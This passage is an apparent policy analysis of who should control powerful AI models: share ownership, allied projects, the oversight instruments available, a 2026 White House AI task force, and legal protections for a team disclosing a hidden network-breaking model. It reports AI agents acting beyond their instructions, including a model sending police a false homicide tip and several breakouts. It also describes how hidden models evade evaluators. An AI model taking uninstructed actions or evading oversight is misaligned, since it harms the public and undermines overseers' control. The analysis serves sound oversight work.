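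Davidson and his colleagues recommend training models to refuse to help with coups and giving several bodies access to the most powerful systems. The first proposal could cause legal trouble in the United States, because such a refusal is a usage restriction trained into the model, which would count as "manipulating" the product under the D.C. Circuit's reading of procurement law. Congress could fix this by requiring such refusals in systems the government buys.

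The state can also weaken outsiders who might criticise it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon has shown the industry what the administration will do to companies that refuse its demands. Courts have since disagreed about the case, but executives can draw a lesson from it without waiting for a final ruling.

Even a well-meaning government could run a project badly, and if it couldn't keep spies out, the model would not be under public control. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers, warns that setting up and securing a national project would not be easy.

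### Shareholders, allies and competition

The argument for handover also assumes that the only options are a private group and one national government. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop AGI under government regulation, with shares open to people and governments around the world. Foreign shareholders would have a legal claim on the profits and some say in the company, which a secret national project would not give them. Bostrom also considers this arrangement practical because companies, stock markets and property law already exist.

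But voting by shares is a poor form of public control. Someone who invests $2,000 in a company worth $2 trillion owns one billionth of it, and much of the world's population has nothing to invest. Shareholders also know only what the company tells them and usually need months to replace a board. Under the three tests, wide share ownership adds some lawful authority but very little knowledge. It also wouldn't stop the government of the country that hosts the data centres from taking command in a crisis.

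A project run jointly by allied governments would spread authority differently. In 2025 William MacAskill and Hadshar suggested Intelsat as a model, which Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Votes depended on investment and use. The American member began with about 61 per cent of the votes, but later agreements capped any member's share at 40 per cent. Under a similar rule for AI, no head of state could direct the project alone, and allies would have less reason to start rival projects.

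But more members mean more staff and officials who could leak the weights, and an alliance of its rivals is unlikely to reassure China. Requiring broad agreement for every use of the network-breaking model would prevent one bad government from misusing it, but if shutting the model down required the same agreement, one bad government could keep it running. The founders would therefore need to set a lower voting threshold for shutting the model down than for using it.

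Hadshar and Davidson argued in 2024 that merging Western developers into one project would probably be a mistake because it would concentrate too much power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in a 2023 study that strict global control of AI would require intrusive surveillance and could itself threaten freedom. He prefers existing law, voluntary standards and competition.

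Thierer's warning is persuasive for ordinary AI models, which thousands of companies can use without endangering anyone, but less so for a model that can break into most networks. Competition gives every developer a reason to release such a model before its rivals do, and courts can award damages only after harm has occurred, such as hospitals losing their records. Some public power over such a model is therefore necessary, but there is still disagreement about which public bodies should hold that power and how they should check one another.

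### What each overseer can see

| Instrument | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | events that a developer has detected and reported | undetected events and hidden projects | a warning or an investigation |
| Outside evaluator | the models, logs and staff that the company makes available | models missing from the company's list, secret use by customers | a warning to the board, or to the public if the contract permits |
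| Whistleblower | what a colleague has noticed | work that few people know about | an investigation |
| Court | evidence that the parties produce | secret programmes whose victims don't know about them | a binding order |
| Inspector general | an agency's records and staff | most of a company's private work | a report and recommendations |
| Congressional committee | what the executive reports, and what the committee can extract by subpoena | operations that officials conceal or classify differently | new laws or a refusal of funds |

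In October 2026 three federal bodies, including the NSA, published voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents (summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises its operator's limits or oversight. The definition excludes cases where an outsider tricks the model into misbehaving. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that it applies even if nobody outside the company is affected, and that companies can also report near-misses. Collecting these reports could show which safeguards fail repeatedly.

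The developer still has to notice the incident. An Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company detected it only in late September and told the police in early October. Other breakouts became known only because independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

Evaluators who work inside a company can check more than the company's own reports. But if managers give them a list of models to test, it won't include any model that staff have hidden from the managers. The evaluators would do better to start with the computers. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and the recorded projects account for 92,000, someone has to explain what the other 8,000 are being used for. No agency has a right to see the audits under the White House accord. But Scott Kupor, who helps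 lead the White House's AI task force, has suggested that officials should be able to verify such findings themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

A colleague may notice the missing chips first. California's SB 53 makes large developers set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. It also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing serious safety incidents. A data-centre technician would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a legal violation. That may not help the technician much, since building a dangerous model in secret is not always illegal.

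Courts have the strongest power to stop a project, but only if somebody brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. British law involves a judge earlier. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner must generally approve a minister's warrant for an intelligence agency to hack a device before the warrant takes effect, except in urgent cases. At least one person outside the agency therefore sees the plan, though the commissioner may know too little about an AI model to foresee what it will do.

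American inspectors general investigate their own agencies and report to Congress. They can obtain records that no outsider would see, but they can't order an agency to stop. The president can also remove them, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

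Congress tightened the rules on covert action in 1991 because of Iran–Contra. The president must now approve each operation in a written "finding", normally before it begins, and can't use one to legalise an operation after the fact. Reagan had tried this in December 1985, and Poindexter later destroyed the document. A finding must also state whether outsiders who are not government contractors will play a significant part. So if a president wants the independent group to disable another country's power grid with its model, he has to tell the congressional intelligence committees that private people are involved. In extraordinary circumstances, he can tell only eight congressional leaders.

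These rules have gaps. "Covert action" excludes operations mainly intended to collect intelligence. It also excludes traditional military activities, which Congress has defined to include secret military cyber operations. The committees should still hear about such work under other reporting rules, but the president doesn't have to sign a finding for it. The few members who receive a notice may also be unable to evaluate it. After a briefing on the NSA's surveillance in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly assess the programme because secrecy prevented him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. A briefing on what a frontier model might do would be at least as technical.

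### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, after a summer of AI break-ins. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for all AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. Its vice chairs are Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

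The group adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Hindustan Times, citing other media, reports that the charter calls for recommendations on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. It is also to consider whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

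Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the charter's adoption started a 120-day countdown that would end on 12 February 2027. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the White House announced that it had formally established the group for 120 days, so the group may also be temporary.

The first meeting created three committees. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. The group also asked the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the group's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility, but the meeting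 did not discuss new laws or rules.

At the group's meeting on 12 November, officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that companies would report them. Accounts differ on whom this would protect. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes it as relief for companies whose defences an AI attack has overwhelmed. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, presents it as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) says it also covers AI companies whose own models carry out attacks. Geller's reading fits better with the administration's statement that the meeting discussed legal fears among critical infrastructure providers, such as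 banks and energy companies. The recommendation does not change the law.

The group met the companies that signed the White House accord on 3 December. The companies will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, CNA reports. That would leave the group 12 days to study the results before its own deadline.

By the three tests, the Super Intelligence Force is still a weak overseer. Congress has not authorised it, as Representative Lori Trahan has complained, and Clayton says that any enforcement would come from the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department. It relies mainly on what companies report. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, the administration had announced no mandatory reporting as of mid-November. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and could push for it.

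Its leaders also have other interests in the companies. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies that want to use frontier models. Michael buys AI for the Pentagon. He wrote the memorandum behind Anthropic's exclusion before he took charge of deciding how Anthropic should report its mistakes. The government's own use of AI is not the announced subject of any of the three committees.

The government's most expert testers may also be losing some of their independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House has good reasons to hear test results quickly, but a tester who reports to the president's staff is less likely to tell Congress that a model the president favours is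 unsafe. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argues that self-regulation can work if companies collaborate with the government and others. Self-regulation also requires someone willing to give bad news to both the companies and the government.

### Whom the concealed team should tell

If the concealed team decides to come forward with its network-breaking model, telling only one sympathetic official, even the president, would probably make matters worse. That official could then use the model too, and nobody responsible for supervising him would know that he had it.

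Telling one agency is better than telling a single official if people outside the agency's operational staff also learn about the model and can object. For the NSA, these people include its lawyers, its inspector general and the congressional committees. If a small office keeps the model in a restricted programme, telling the agency is not much different from telling one official. Agencies also have different powers. The FBI can obtain a warrant and secure the computers but has no general authority to run the model for its own purposes. The Commerce Department's testers can judge how dangerous the model is, but they can't seize it.

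Congress can hold hearings, demand documents and pass laws, and disclosure to a committee makes it harder for the executive to conceal the matter. But a committee has no police force and no suitable place to store dangerous weights. A single member told in private can alert colleagues but cannot act for Congress, and can issue a subpoena alone only if the committee's rules allow it.

No single disclosure passes all three tests. The team needs to reach the board of the company that owns the model, a law enforcement agency that can secure every copy, and an overseer outside that agency, such as a congressional committee. A lawyer can contact all three at nearly the same time, so that nobody has time to hide the model or start using it. Securing every copy matters more than the order of disclosure. If one engineer keeps the weights on a disk at home, the board and the agencies would not control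 the project even if they knew everything about it.

The independent group has no board, so it would have to rely more on the agency and the outside overseer. If its copy is stolen, it should include the owner. The open company already has most of this structure, but it would still need to make sure the customer's overseers, not just the customer, know what the model can do.

### Whether coming forward is safe

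As of early December 2026, the United States has no amnesty for people who reveal an unauthorised AI project. A few laws and policies offer partial protection, and most of them help the company more than the team.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 is the most useful law for an employee. It protects a person from liability under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A team member could therefore give the FBI technical evidence about the model without that disclosure being trade secret theft. The protection would not cover offering the model to an agency for the agency to use, and it does not excuse earlier crimes such as breaking into a colleague's account.

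Justice Department policies give a company a good chance of avoiding prosecution if it reports its own crimes promptly, cooperates and repairs the harm. Cooperation normally includes identifying the employees responsible. So if the board discovers the project first, it has a strong reason to report the team before the team can report itself. The department also offers not to prosecute some individuals, but its standing programme for doing so focuses on corruption and financial crime.

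Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the Justice Department's own task force, created in October. The task force will develop guidance on AI prosecutions and on evaluating companies' compliance, so it could spell out what leniency people can expect if they come forward. It can also ask local prosecutors to notify it before they seek charges or settle an AI case, which could make promises to defendants more consistent. This also brings such cases closer to political appointees, since the task force's two leaders report to the attorney general, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

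Congress can offer a different kind of immunity. A committee can, by a two-thirds vote, obtain a court order that compels a witness to testify but forbids prosecutors to use the testimony, or evidence derived from it, against him. The attorney general can briefly delay the order but can't veto it. North benefited from such an order. His case also shows the drawback for the public, because the committee learned what had happened but the prosecutor lost the convictions he had won against North. A team member can't demand this immunity, and prosecutors can still charge him if they have independent evidence.

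The 12-month relief that the Super Intelligence Force recommended in November is too uncertain to rely on. Even on the broadest reading, it concerns only cyber incidents, and it does not bind prosecutors or private plaintiffs. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share information about digital threats, but it does not cover the crime of building up a stolen model in secret, and it was due to expire in December 2026.

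Candid reports can also be dangerous to the people who write them. Hoefer observes that a good report may lay out what engineers knew and when, which is what a prosecutor or plaintiff wants. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s by letting pilots send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA instead of the regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded.

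Such a scheme would suit an open company's mistakes but not a concealed project, whose members acted on purpose. Competition law offers a closer model. The first member of an illegal cartel to confess and cooperate can escape prosecution, which gives each member a reason to confess before the others. Congress could make a similar offer to the first person who reveals a hidden frontier model and surrenders every copy. Some would see this as a reward for wrongdoing, and it could tempt a team to build in secret and confess later. The offer should therefore exclude anyone who has already used the model to cause harm.

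Until such a law exists, the team's safest course is to stop running the model, preserve the logs and have a criminal lawyer negotiate with federal prosecutors before anyone identifies the members. An agreement with one federal prosecutor's office may not bind other offices, and it doesn't bind California. The team may also hope for a presidential pardon, which several Iran–Contra defendants received, but a pardon depends on the president's goodwill and covers only federal crimes.
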